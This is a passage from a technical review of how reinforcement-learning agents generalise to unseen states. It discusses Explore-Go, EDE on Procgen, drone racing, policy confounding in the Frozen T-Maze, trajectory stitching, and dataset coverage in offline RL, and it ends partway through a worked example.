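The baseline was APPO, an asynchronous version of PPO, with a network that had memory. In the Explore-Go version, each training episode began with up to 200 steps of exploration, out of a maximum of 525. Both versions ran for 500 million frames with 20 seeds. They reached similar scores in training, but Explore-Go scored significantly higher in testing.

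The test differs from training in the vest's position and the agent's starting place, but only the change in vest position makes the test states unreachable. The ten training seeds set the vest's position and the agent's starting place and heading, while the test used all possible starting places. The maze stayed the same, so the agent could have walked to any of those places in training. Explore-Go gives the agent practice from more places, which might raise the score even if the agent became no better at finding a vest in a new position. Testing new starting places with the four vest positions used in training would separate the two effects.

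The new vest position also doesn't change what the agent sees until the vest comes into view or the agent has found all four old positions empty, so much of a test episode can look just like training.

### Simulated robots

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated robot tasks. In two of them, Finger Turn and Reacher, the agent has to bring part of a robot to a target that it cannot move. Weltevrede and colleagues list six tasks in the suite as having unreachable test contexts for this reason. In the others, the robot can get from any starting configuration to any other, so every context is reachable.

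They added Explore-Go to SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy method for continuous actions, and to RAD, which is SAC with random image cropping as data augmentation.

| | SAC | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | A short list of numbers | Images |
| Training configurations | 5 | 30 |
| Seeds | 30 | 10 |
| Effect of Explore-Go on the test score | Slight gain, of "questionable significance" | Significant gain, at least in Finger Turn |

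Each seed had its own training configurations, so the confidence intervals also reflect the choice of configurations. The clearer gain with images fits the idea that exploration works like data augmentation, since images contain more irrelevant detail that a network can overfit to. But the number of configurations and the algorithm also changed, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

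"Unreachable" is also a coarse label here. A random test target almost never coincides exactly with a training target, so it almost always counts as unreachable, whether it lies a millimetre from one or on the far side of the workspace.

The 2026 article acknowledges that most of the tasks it uses to test Explore-Go consist of reaching a target state. Such tasks suit the method because the agent can attempt the same task from almost anywhere exploration leaves it. In a game where the agent must survive or collect many things, an exploration phase could use up the rewards or end the episode.

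### Explore-Go on Procgen

Procgen contains 16 varied games. In their 2024 preprint, Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO with and without Explore-Go on the first 200 levels of each game, then tested on 100 levels from the full range, with five seeds. They considered all the test levels unreachable because the space of possible levels is so large and diverse. They were judging how unlikely a match is, whereas the argument about the vest rests on what the agent can do.

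Explore-Go made no clear difference to test scores in 11 of the 16 games. It was perhaps slightly worse in two (Chaser and Ninja) and perhaps better in three (Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot). With that many games and five seeds, a few apparent differences could easily be due to chance.

In the three games with apparent gains, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent hardly moves. The researchers suspected that their exploration agent was weak and often failed to reach interesting new starting states. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about coverage, since the method may not have increased it much. The 2026 article omits these mixed results and instead reports results on Four Rooms, ViZDoom and the Control Suite.

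### EDE: exploring where more data would help

Jiang and colleagues followed their grid experiments with EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). It builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. EDE's network has five output heads, each making its own prediction.

Suppose two heads agree that an action is equally likely to return 0 or 10. The outcome is uncertain, but trying the action again would teach the agent little. If one head predicts 3 and the other predicts 5, more data could settle the matter. EDE explores only to reduce this second kind of uncertainty, which it measures by

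σ²(s, a) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)².

Here M is the number of heads, and N is the number of quantiles each head uses to describe its distribution. θᵢⱼ is head i's estimate of quantile j, and θ̄ⱼ is the average of θᵢⱼ over the heads. In the example, σ² is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The distinction matters when an agent trains on many levels, because similar scenes from different levels can lead to different returns. A bonus for all uncertainty would keep sending the agent back to such scenes.

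EDE picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βσ(s, a). Its TEE component, which also appears in the Four Rooms comparison, gives the 64 parallel workers β values from 18 down to about 0.5.

In the 2023 Procgen experiments, which used the standard protocol and five seeds, EDE's median test score was almost three times QR-DQN's. Its mean score was about the same as IDAAC's, then the best policy-optimisation method.

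In the ablations, both the uncertainty bonus and TEE contributed to EDE's performance. QR-DQN with only TEE did worse than QR-DQN with only the bonus, which did worse than full EDE. Exploration in general does not explain the gain, since DQN with a bonus for total uncertainty did worse than ordinary DQN. The Four Rooms comparison between TEE and Explore-Go left out the uncertainty bonus, which mattered more than TEE on Procgen.

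### Better generalisation or better training?

The median hides large differences between games. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) measures how well random play does on new levels. The table lists those scores as a reference point beside Jiang and colleagues' results for six games. The evaluation set-ups differ, so small gaps between the scores mean little.

| Game | PPO, training | EDE, training | PPO, test | EDE, test | Random play, test |
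|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 15.9 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 0.5 |
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 0.8 |
| Starpilot | 29.0 | 46.9 | 24.9 | 49.6 | 1.7 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

In Miner, EDE scored about as badly in training as in the test, so it never learned the game. Heist is a real failure to generalise, because EDE learned to play the training levels but did worse than random play on new ones.

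In 13 of the 16 games, whichever of EDE and PPO scored higher in training also scored higher in the test. EDE's average test score was higher than PPO's in eight games, and its training score was also higher in all eight. In five of the other eight games, EDE scored lower than PPO on both.

Jiang and colleagues themselves raise the explanation that better exploration may improve training, which may then improve test scores. They compared seven other algorithms and found a strong correlation between training and test scores in many of the games. They note that both explanations could be true at once. The Four Rooms experiment with five exploration schedules did not have this problem because training return was much the same for all five.

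Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Keshari trained PPO for 8 million steps and tested the same networks on the same new Miner levels in two ways. The agent scored 5.93 when it sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.60, worse than random play, when it always took the most probable action. A forecast based only on the training data would have predicted the same score for both.

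Keshari's audit of published code also found that the EDE study compared agents that chose their actions in different ways. The PPO baseline sampled actions from its policy's probabilities, whereas EDE took a random action 5% of the time and its highest-valued action otherwise.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses Procgen, training on 200 levels and testing on others. A higher Procgen score is not enough to infer that an agent covered more states, because methods that do not target exploration also raise scores. For example, *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds to PPO a penalty that favours simpler policy networks, and reports higher final test performance in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and Starpilot and faster learning in Jumper.

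For the Control Suite, *From Observations to Events* (2026) uses DMC-GB2, a generalisation benchmark with six tasks, so its scores cannot be compared with the Finger Turn and Reacher scores above.

### Crafter mostly measures discovery

Crafter is a Minecraft-style survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on it for 1 million steps, with ten runs. EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the DQN variant on which they built EDE for this experiment, and 4.6% for PPO. LSTM-SPCNN, a larger, specially designed network, scored 12.1%. This version of EDE did not use TEE because it had only one worker, so TEE cannot explain the gain over Rainbow.

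The result is weak evidence about transfer. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, including during training, and Jiang and colleagues state that it does not test generalisation to new environments. The score also rewards exploration directly. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) explains that unlocking a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%.

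The low scores from 2023 also reflect short training. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an ordinary PPO agent that trained for 100 billion steps on a faster version of the game with symbolic observations. It learned to earn almost every achievement in each episode. A copy saved after 10 billion steps collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes.

*Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) uses Crafter to test transfer. Its language-model agents practise in fixed worlds and play in new ones, whose states never enter the training data. The smaller model earned an average of 8.40 achievements in new worlds, up from 7.19 with supervised fine-tuning alone. The method teaches the model to make better use of its own intermediate predictions and is not designed to widen its coverage of states.

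### Racing drones on unseen tracks

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, varied the training tasks themselves. They trained one policy to fly a drone through gates on 96 simulated tracks at once. The system tended to replace a track with a new one when the policy stopped improving on it, and made about 3,000 replacements. They tested the policy on 40 unseen tracks, nine designed by people and 31 produced by the same generator as the training tracks.

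| Policy | Success rate on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| Many tracks, with measured positions and speeds | 69.8% |
| Many tracks, with camera images and some measurements | 60.8% |
| Environment as Policy, an earlier method that adapts its training tracks | 2.4% |
| One training track | 0.0% |

The first policy also completed all four tracks on which the researchers flew a real drone.

A drone cannot move the gates, so every new track is unreachable if the state includes the whole layout. But the first policy receives only the drone's motion, its previous action and the relative positions of the next two gates. Two different tracks can therefore give it the same inputs for a stretch. If the training tracks had six to eight gates each, like the test tracks, the policy trained on roughly 20,000 stretches between gates. A new track may consist mostly of stretches that resemble these. Giving the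 policy a memory lowered its score, which suggests that two gates are enough information.

Policies trained on only one track failed. One had trained on a track whose first turn was to the right. On an unseen track it also turned right, which was the wrong way, and crashed. During training, turning right at the first gate had worked as well as turning towards the next gate, much as colour had worked as well as position in the cross-shaped world.

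In another test, Green and colleagues added a gate to a policy's training track, directly on the path it already flew. The policy cleared the gate and then crashed, although it only had to keep to its usual path. The training data covered that path completely if a state is defined by the drone's position and speed. But the extra gate changed the policy's input, so to the policy these states were new.

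Further comparisons show how much test scores depend on factors other than the number of training tracks. Green and colleagues scored each policy by its success divided by lap time, averaged over the test tracks. With 96 fixed tracks and no weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, the score was 0.100. Replacing tracks once progress stalled raised it to about 0.111, while replacing them at random lowered it slightly. The full system, which also used weight decay, scored 0.165. If nothing else differed between these runs, adding weight decay raised the score more than adding about 3,000 tracks did.

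Placing the gates on the training tracks at random, instead of along a smooth curve, lowered the full system's score to 0.081. Random placement allows a wider range of layouts, but fewer of them resemble the test tracks, and some may be impossible to fly. The drop fits the view that states should be weighted by how often the test requires them, although impossible tracks could also have hampered learning in general.

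One could test coverage directly here, because the input is a short list of numbers. The test would measure how far each stretch of a test track is from the most similar stretch in training, then check whether the drone crashes more often where that distance is large. Green and colleagues use success rates to compare training methods, so these rates do not show whether the failures, the remaining 30%, happened on unfamiliar stretches.

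## Covered states on which policies still fail

A policy can fail in states that the agent reached during training and once handled correctly. Such failures are harder to predict from coverage than a drone's crash on a new track, where the drone may have met something unfamiliar. They happen even in very small mazes, where it is possible to see why.

### A signal that the agent stops using

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, then must walk to the right-hand end of the maze and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the other and −0.1 for every step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of recent observations, so the agent can still use the signal later.

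PPO agents settled on one shortest route for each signal, along the top of the maze for green and along the bottom for purple. Once an agent always does this, its location after the first move shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal from then on and still collect the full reward.

The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that makes the agent slide from the upper route to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that saw green and slid to the lower route then goes to the purple goal. PPO's average return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents committed to their routes.

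The ice changes what happens on the squares it covers, so those states are strictly speaking new. But the agent chooses the wrong goal after leaving the ice, where the rules are the same as in training. It could also have walked from the top route to the bottom one in the original maze. Suau and colleagues use the term out-of-trajectory generalisation for acting well on routes that the agent's policy does not normally take through the same environment. In their example, an office robot takes a corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to fetch copies. When the corridor is blocked, it goes through the printer room to get coffee but comes back with copies.

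### Enough information for one policy

A network's representation is the part of its input that it actually uses. Write Φ(s) for the representation of state s. It is a Markov representation if it determines the reward,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) for every state s and action a,

and also the probability of each next representation. In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location.

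A π-Markov representation must meet these conditions only in the states that policy π visits, and only for the actions π takes there. For an agent that keeps to its two routes, location alone is enough after the first move, and a policy that never moves needs no information.

An agent following the optimal policy always receives +1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. If we place it there regardless of the signal, it receives +1 or −1. Suau and colleagues call a representation confounded by the policy if its predictions of rewards or next states change when the agent is placed somewhere instead of getting there by following the policy. They prove that this happens whenever a π-Markov representation leaves out something that the smallest Markov representation includes.

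The training contexts in the coloured cross tied colour to the starting arm, whereas in the T-Maze, location becomes tied to the signal only through the agent's own policy.

A π-Markov representation can rely on irrelevant information. If the start and the route never vary, the number of steps taken determines where the agent is, so the agent can choose its actions from the step count alone. After a single slip, it then takes all its later actions in the wrong places.

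Suau and colleagues tested whether PPO had stopped using the signal by swapping the signal's colour in the network's input and measuring how much the action probabilities changed at each location. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, near the goals, which showed that the agents had learned to use the signal there. They then lost this ability, and by 100,000 steps the swap mattered only at the start.

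### Which measure would have predicted the failure?

The agent could reach every location in the original maze after either signal, so every state it enters after the ice is reachable. A forecast based on reachability would therefore have wrongly predicted that the policy would generalise.

Explored coverage would probably have given the wrong prediction too. Suau and colleagues do not report visit counts, but the agents could hardly have learned that the signal matters in the top right without arriving there after each colour. This does not contradict the guarantee for reachable contexts, which applies only if the final policy acts optimally in every reachable state.

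Recent training data give a better forecast. These PPO agents learned from 128 steps at a time, or about 16 episodes if a route takes eight steps. Once an agent consistently takes the top route after green and the bottom route after purple, a batch no longer contains the bottom route after green. The batch therefore lacks the histories that the ice produces, and checking for those histories would correctly predict failure. Counting recent locations would not be enough, because the batch still includes both routes.

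### Keeping other routes in the data

If the missing routes cause the failure, keeping them in the data should prevent it. Suau and colleagues tested this with ten seeds per agent.

| Agent | Result in the icy maze |
|---|---|
| PPO | Return rises, then falls |
| PPO, with 20% of actions replaced by random ones | No decline after the agent has learned the task |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | Optimal |
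| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps | Return falls |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps, 10% random actions to the end | Can still generalise |

In every row except the last, DQN's exploration rate fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. The smaller buffer had therefore lost all the data from that exploration by step 30,000, while the larger one still held it at step 100,000. If training continues long enough, a larger buffer only postpones the problem.

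PPO also failed in the two other mazes. In one, Diversion, the agent observes its exact row and column, so PPO can fail even without hidden information. The best route stays in the top row, and the agent learns to ignore which row it is in. A diversion sign then forces it into the bottom row.

In the third maze, Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it normally has the key by the time it gets near the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key and tries to open the door anyway. Adding random actions did not solve this.

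A later study, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggests why. It uses a version of the corridor with two actions, left and right, and measures how often an agent stands next to the door without the key.

| Probability of choosing the better action | Visits next to the door without the key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 90% | Less than 0.1% |

When an agent has two actions and 20% of its choices are replaced with random ones, it still takes the better action 90% of the time. If the noise in the earlier corridor worked similarly, it would have produced almost no examples of the state in which every test begins. More noise would produce more examples, but too much can change which policy is best, as Suau and colleagues point out. For example, a robot near a cliff would have to stay farther from the edge.

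Similar failures occur in simulated robots. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) started trained agents from reachable states that other agents had visited in the same environment, and found that agents that normally performed well often did badly. As one remedy, they tried starting some training episodes from the states of other trained agents. Like Explore-Go, this gives the agent more varied starting states.

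### What the advantage function changes

PPO adjusts the probability of each action it has tried, by an amount that depends on a weight. The weight can be the action's Q-value, but PPO normally uses the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Suau argues that this subtraction counteracts policy confounding. In Key2Door, an agent next to the door might have a representation that contains only its location. Moving right is worth 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not. With Q-values as weights, each success strengthens the habit of moving right there, and failures don't weaken it because their weight is zero.

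With advantages, the weights depend on how common each case is. Under a random policy, moving right has a weight of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Under a policy that picks the better action 90% of the time, the weights are 0.006 and −0.994. The common success hardly changes the policy any more, while the rare failure still has a large effect. The general formula is

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

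Here P is the pair's share of the state-action pairs with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. As a pair becomes more common, the first factor shrinks towards zero.

With unlimited data, weighting by Q-values would give the same average update as weighting by advantages. The two differ in small batches, where the rare case may not appear at all. When it doesn't, the agent strongly reinforces its habit if the weights are Q-values, but barely changes if they are advantages.

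In Suau's experiments, PPO with advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three mazes, while PPO with Q-values did badly in the test versions. Yet PPO failed in the earlier experiments, even though it uses advantages by default. Suau hypothesises that most implementations remove this benefit by rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. In Key2Door, turning this rescaling on did make the agents fail.

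The changed weight also affected the data the agents collected later. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained with advantages kept using several routes, while those trained with Q-values settled on one per signal. Recent coverage might therefore have predicted which agents would succeed. It is unclear how much of the benefit came directly from the weighting and how much from the more varied routes that followed. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, because these mazes were designed to expose the problem.

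### Familiar states and goals in new pairs

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent has seen both the signal and the location before, but it fails when they appear in a combination missing from its recent data. The same problem arises in goal-conditioned learning, where one policy π(a | s, g) has to reach many goals. The agent may have seen the state s and the goal g in separate trajectories but never together.

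Ghugare, Geist and colleagues studied this in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024), using fixed datasets collected by several policies. Some methods treat such data as examples to imitate. They take a state and action from a trajectory, choose a later state in the same trajectory as the goal, and train the network to produce that action given the state and goal. The state and goal in each training pair therefore always come from the same trajectory.

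Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to reach a goal from a state when the two never occur in the same trajectory but can be connected by combining trajectories in the data. Ghugare and colleagues measure it as success on test state-goal pairs minus success on training pairs. Training pairs come from following one data-collecting policy throughout, while test pairs come from a policy that imitates the whole dataset and can therefore switch between those policies' behaviour at any step.

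Their smallest example has five states. Half of the trajectories go from state 2 up through state 3 to state 5, and the other half go from state 1 right through state 3 to state 4. No trajectory contains both 2 and 4. A policy that imitates the combined data goes up or right from state 3 with equal probability, so it gets from 2 to 4 half the time. Measured in discounted time, the share that this policy spends in state 4 after starting from 2 is

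(1 − γ)(γ²/2 + γ³/2 + …) = γ²/2,

or about 0.4 with γ = 0.9. In the data, the share is zero however many trajectories one collects.

Q-learning can solve the task by bootstrapping. For goal 4, it learns that moving right from state 3 succeeds, and then that moving up from state 2 leads to state 3. Joining parts of separate trajectories in this way is called stitching. Imitation doesn't bootstrap, so it isn't guaranteed to find the route.

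Since the goal is part of the state, state 2 with goal 4 is a new state, even though state 2 and goal 4 each appear in training. It is also unreachable, because training with goal 4 always starts in state 1, and no sequence of moves up and right leads from there to state 2.

### Testing imitation on new pairs

Imitation methods had done well on maze datasets from the D4RL benchmark, which were meant to require stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs already appeared in the training data. They built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed mainly in its own region of the maze, with small overlaps between regions, and tested pairs that spanned two regions.

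Both imitation methods, RvS and Decision Transformer, struggled. RvS uses a fully connected network, while Decision Transformer also takes the recent history as input. Neither training Decision Transformer on ten times as much data (10 million steps) nor adding layers helped much. More data of the same kind adds examples of pairs already in the training set but doesn't supply the missing ones.

Ghugare and colleagues then added the missing pairs artificially. Suppose a training example consists of state 2, the action "up" and goal 3.

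1. Look for a state close to the goal in another trajectory. Here state 3 itself also lies on the way from 1 to 4.
2. Pick a later state in that trajectory, such as 4.
3. Use it as the new goal, which gives the example "from state 2, with goal 4, go up".

This improved both RvS and Decision Transformer on five of the six maze tasks. It also improved RvS on all four image-based tasks and Decision Transformer on three of them. But it needs a reliable measure of closeness. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but far apart by any path the agent can take, and then the new example could teach the agent the wrong action.

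Success on an unseen pair also does not prove that a policy can stitch. In another five-state example, Decision Transformer solved the unseen pair with three of ten random seeds. The three successful networks had learned to go up from the starting state regardless of the goal. The other seven had learned to go right from any state when the goal was 4. All ten had trained on the same data, so no measure of coverage could have predicted which would succeed. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten failed.

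### Is temporal-difference learning necessary?

Bootstrapping is central to temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning. Monte Carlo methods instead learn from the outcomes that followed in the same trajectory, so they have no explicit way to join trajectories. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested whether Monte Carlo methods can stitch trajectories together anyway. They distinguished three cases by what the training data contain.

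| Case | Training data for getting from s to g |
|---|---|
| No stitching | Complete trajectories between other starts and goals of the same kind |
| Exact stitching | One trajectory from s to a waypoint and another from that same waypoint to g |
| Generalised stitching | Trajectories from s and to g, but with no waypoint in common |

Their agents move boxes to target squares on an open grid. They can pick boxes up and put them down anywhere, so they cannot get stuck. The agents collect their own data over 500 million steps in each run.

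The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a six-by-six board. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter of the board and the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, DQN with bootstrapping was almost perfect in both training and the test, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. DQN's test score fell as the number of boxes grew, reaching 0% with four.

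Reachability does not predict this decline. An agent could reach a test situation during a training episode by carrying the boxes to the quarter diagonally opposite the goal, but an agent that is good at the training task has no reason to do so.

The states covered by efficient training are more informative. Suppose training episodes only place boxes in the starting quarter and the goal quarter. We can then count how many of the possible box layouts occur in training, ignoring moments when the agent is carrying a box.

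| Boxes | Possible layouts | Layouts within two adjacent quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 468 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,928 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 11,736 | 20% |

The share falls along with DQN's test score. It doesn't limit success, because an agent could stay within the familiar layouts by moving every box to an adjacent quarter before moving any to the goal. But if it carries one box to the diagonal quarter too early, it creates a layout it may never have seen. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw more of these failures as the number of boxes grew.

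The Few-to-Many task avoids the problem. In training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent has to move only the rest, while in the test it has to move them all. Every layout possible in the test also occurs in training, and only the combination of layout and goal is new. With three boxes, one already in place during training, nearly all the methods did almost as well in the test as in training, except a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues think explored too little. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both families of methods.

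Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping is neither necessary for stitching nor always sufficient. They suggest that Monte Carlo methods stitch implicitly, by learning similar representations for related states. However, these methods did well only when the test layouts were familiar, and all the evidence comes from simple grids.

Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues found a larger role for temporal-difference learning in a more recent study, *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026). They trained imitation policies on short trajectories through four mazes and tested them on longer routes. They also trained a model to generate states the agent might reach later, and used those states as extra goals.

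| Training goals | Average success |
|---|---|
| From the same trajectory only | 31% |
| Half from a model trained by Monte Carlo learning | 37% |
| Half from a model trained by a mix of Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning | 79% |

The Monte Carlo model mostly generated goals within the length of the training trajectories, so it added few new pairs. The mixed model generated goals that the agent could reach only by joining several trajectories. The recorded data were the same in all three cases, so their coverage cannot explain the difference between 31% and 79%. The results do not directly conflict with those of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, whose agents collected their own data and learned values from it.

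### Which unit must the data cover?

A defender of the coverage criterion could reply that these failures come from counting the wrong thing. In the Frozen T-Maze, one should count the signal together with the location, and in goal-conditioned tasks, pairs of states and goals. Methods that compare actions need counts of state-action pairs, because seeing what happens when the agent moves left next to a door does not show what moving right is worth. If one also counts only recent data, a lack of coverage would have predicted most of the failures above.

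This reply is reasonable, but almost every test case is new if coverage is measured with a stricter unit, and the safest unit is the whole history. If the agent in the T-Maze can move in four directions, each signal allows 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, while a PPO batch contains about 16 episodes. Zhang and Jiang show that the density ratio for a history is the product of the ratios for its actions. If the test policy always takes an action that the data-collecting policy takes 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.11 for one step but about 37,600 for 100 steps.

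The number of state-goal pairs also grows quickly. Eight boxes on a five-by-five board have about 1.1 million layouts, so there are over a trillion pairs of current and target layouts. Even 500 million steps would be only one for every 2,300 pairs.

A common way to cover more pairs is to combine recorded steps with goals drawn at random from the whole dataset. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, point out that covering all combinations would take an intractably large dataset. Random pairing also creates many pairs in which the agent cannot reach the goal, and these make the policy worse. They train a classifier to estimate which goals are reachable from each step and sample those goals more often, which improved results on simulated robot tasks.

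Stricter units of coverage also make forecasts too pessimistic. A forecast that required each test pair to occur within a single training trajectory would have predicted failure for the imitation policies that succeeded 79% of the time and for DQN with one box.

One compromise is to use the coarsest unit that still contains everything relevant. In the T-Maze, that unit is the signal and the location together, which gives two cases per location instead of thousands of histories. But this requires knowing which facts are relevant, and Suau and colleagues note that such a representation is usually intractable to compute.

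A state-goal pair could count as covered if recorded steps form a chain from the state to the goal. State 2 with goal 4 would then count, because the data contain steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Whether this predicts success depends on the algorithm, since Q-learning can use the chain and plain imitation may not. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) describe a property that would help, which is that a policy heading for a distant goal takes the same actions as it would for a waypoint on the way there. They prove that, under some assumptions, a policy can have this property and can succeed on distant goals after training only on near ones.

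Trajectories must also meet to form a chain. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant walking on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in a room, which rarely does. In most realistic tasks, trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state, so one has to decide how close two trajectories must come to count as connected.

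## Studies of fixed datasets: how closely coverage tracks performance

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps and cannot act in the environment. Researchers can therefore compute coverage before training and train the same algorithm on datasets with different coverage, without the agent changing its own data as it learns. However, most offline studies test the policy on the task that produced the data, so they give only indirect evidence about transfer.

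### Why missing actions do more harm offline

An online agent that overestimates an untried action will soon try it and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang illustrate this with a factory operation that can run on any of three machines. The dataset has rewards of −3 for the first machine and −5 for the second, but no examples of the third. If the network estimates a reward of −1 for the third machine, the agent will choose it, even though it is the worst of the three.

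A common remedy is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training objective. For a recorded step with action a in state s, the penalty is

α × (log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′ and α sets the strength. With α = 1, a recorded step on the first machine has a penalty of about 2.14 if the guess for the third machine is −1, but only 0.17 if the guess is −6. Training therefore pushes down the values of actions that the data lack. The resulting policy mostly keeps to recorded actions, so it may not need data on the bad ones.

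### Measuring coverage and quality

Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two measures for a dataset D. The first is state-action coverage,

SACo(D) = u(D) / u(D_ref),

where u counts distinct state-action pairs and D_ref is a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. They used the replay dataset, which holds everything an online DQN agent did while learning the task. The second is trajectory quality,

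TQ(D) = (g(D) − g(D_min)) / (g(D_expert) − g(D_min)),

where g is the average return per trajectory, D_min comes from a random policy and D_expert from the best policy found in online training.

One floor plan and goal in the small Four Rooms grid allow up to 468 state-action pairs. If the replay dataset contains 400 of them, a dataset of the same size that repeats one perfect ten-step route has a coverage of 10/400 = 0.025 and a quality of about 1. A dataset with all 468 pairs has a coverage of 1.17, so a coverage of 1 does not mean that a dataset contains every possible pair.

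Like percentage coverage, this measure does not work when states are real numbers, because any two datasets of equal size then have nearly the same count. Dividing the space into cells avoids this, but the result depends on their size. A thousand recorded states can fill every cell of a 10 × 10 grid, but at most 0.1% of a 1,000 × 1,000 grid. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest estimating entropy explicitly in continuous spaces.

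### Which algorithms depend on coverage

Schweighofer and colleagues collected data in six small deterministic environments in five ways: from a random policy, from an expert, from a mix of 80% random and 20% expert data, from an expert that acted at random 20% of the time, and from the full replay of online training. They repeated this five times, which gave 150 datasets. They then trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

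| Algorithms | How they learn | Data on which they did well |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, QR-DQN, REM | Q-learning with no constraint on the policy | High coverage |
| Behavioural cloning | Imitates the recorded actions | High quality |
| BCQ, CQL, CRR | Learn values but stay close to the recorded actions | High coverage, high quality, or moderate amounts of both |

Two further methods, which estimate the value of the policy that collected the data, were very sensitive to the environment and dataset but tended to perform better with high coverage. Predicting performance from coverage alone would therefore be useful for DQN but misleading for imitation.

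The way the data were collected affects both their quality and their coverage. Expert data usually have high quality and low coverage, while random data have the reverse, so comparing them cannot show which property caused a difference in performance. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested each policy in the environment at regular intervals during training and reported the best result, which inflates the scores. Someone with only the dataset cannot choose a policy this way, and may end up with one whose performance is less predictable from coverage.

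### Adding the missing pairs

Santos and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage by training DQN and CQL on two versions of each dataset. They collected the first version in six environments, using policies that ranged from optimal to deliberately bad. They then made a second version in which every state-action pair appeared at least once.

DQN often failed on near-optimal data. It did better as the policy that collected the data took more random actions, but in some environments it got worse again when the actions became too random. Adding the missing state-action pairs improved DQN substantially in all six environments and made little difference to CQL. Because the rest of the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that missing pairs cause many of DQN's failures. Santos and colleagues explain that bootstrapping carries errors from neighbouring states into the values along a good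 route, whereas CQL's penalty keeps those errors from spreading.

Complete coverage did not guarantee good performance. Even when the data included every pair, both algorithms did worse if the data's distribution was far from that of every optimal policy. Santos and colleagues suggest that such data make it harder for correct values to pass from one state to the next. Complete coverage was not necessary either. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, DQN earned a normalised reward of 0.97 from data that covered 68% of the pairs and 0.94 from data spread evenly over all of them.

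### The right pairs in the wrong proportions

Santos and colleagues give a small example of how an agent can fail even when the dataset contains every state-action pair. In the first of two states, action A gives a reward of 100 and usually ends the episode, but leads to the second state 1% of the time. Action B gives −10 and always leads to the second state. There, A gives −35 and B gives 30, and both end the episode. The agent should therefore choose A in the first state and B in the second.

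The agent's value function uses one adjustable number, w, for both values of action A. It estimates A as w in the first state and 1.25w in the second, while B has a separate number in each state. The true values of A are 100.3 and −35, so no single w fits both. The values below come from fitting w by least squares, which gives more weight to the state that occurs more often in the data.

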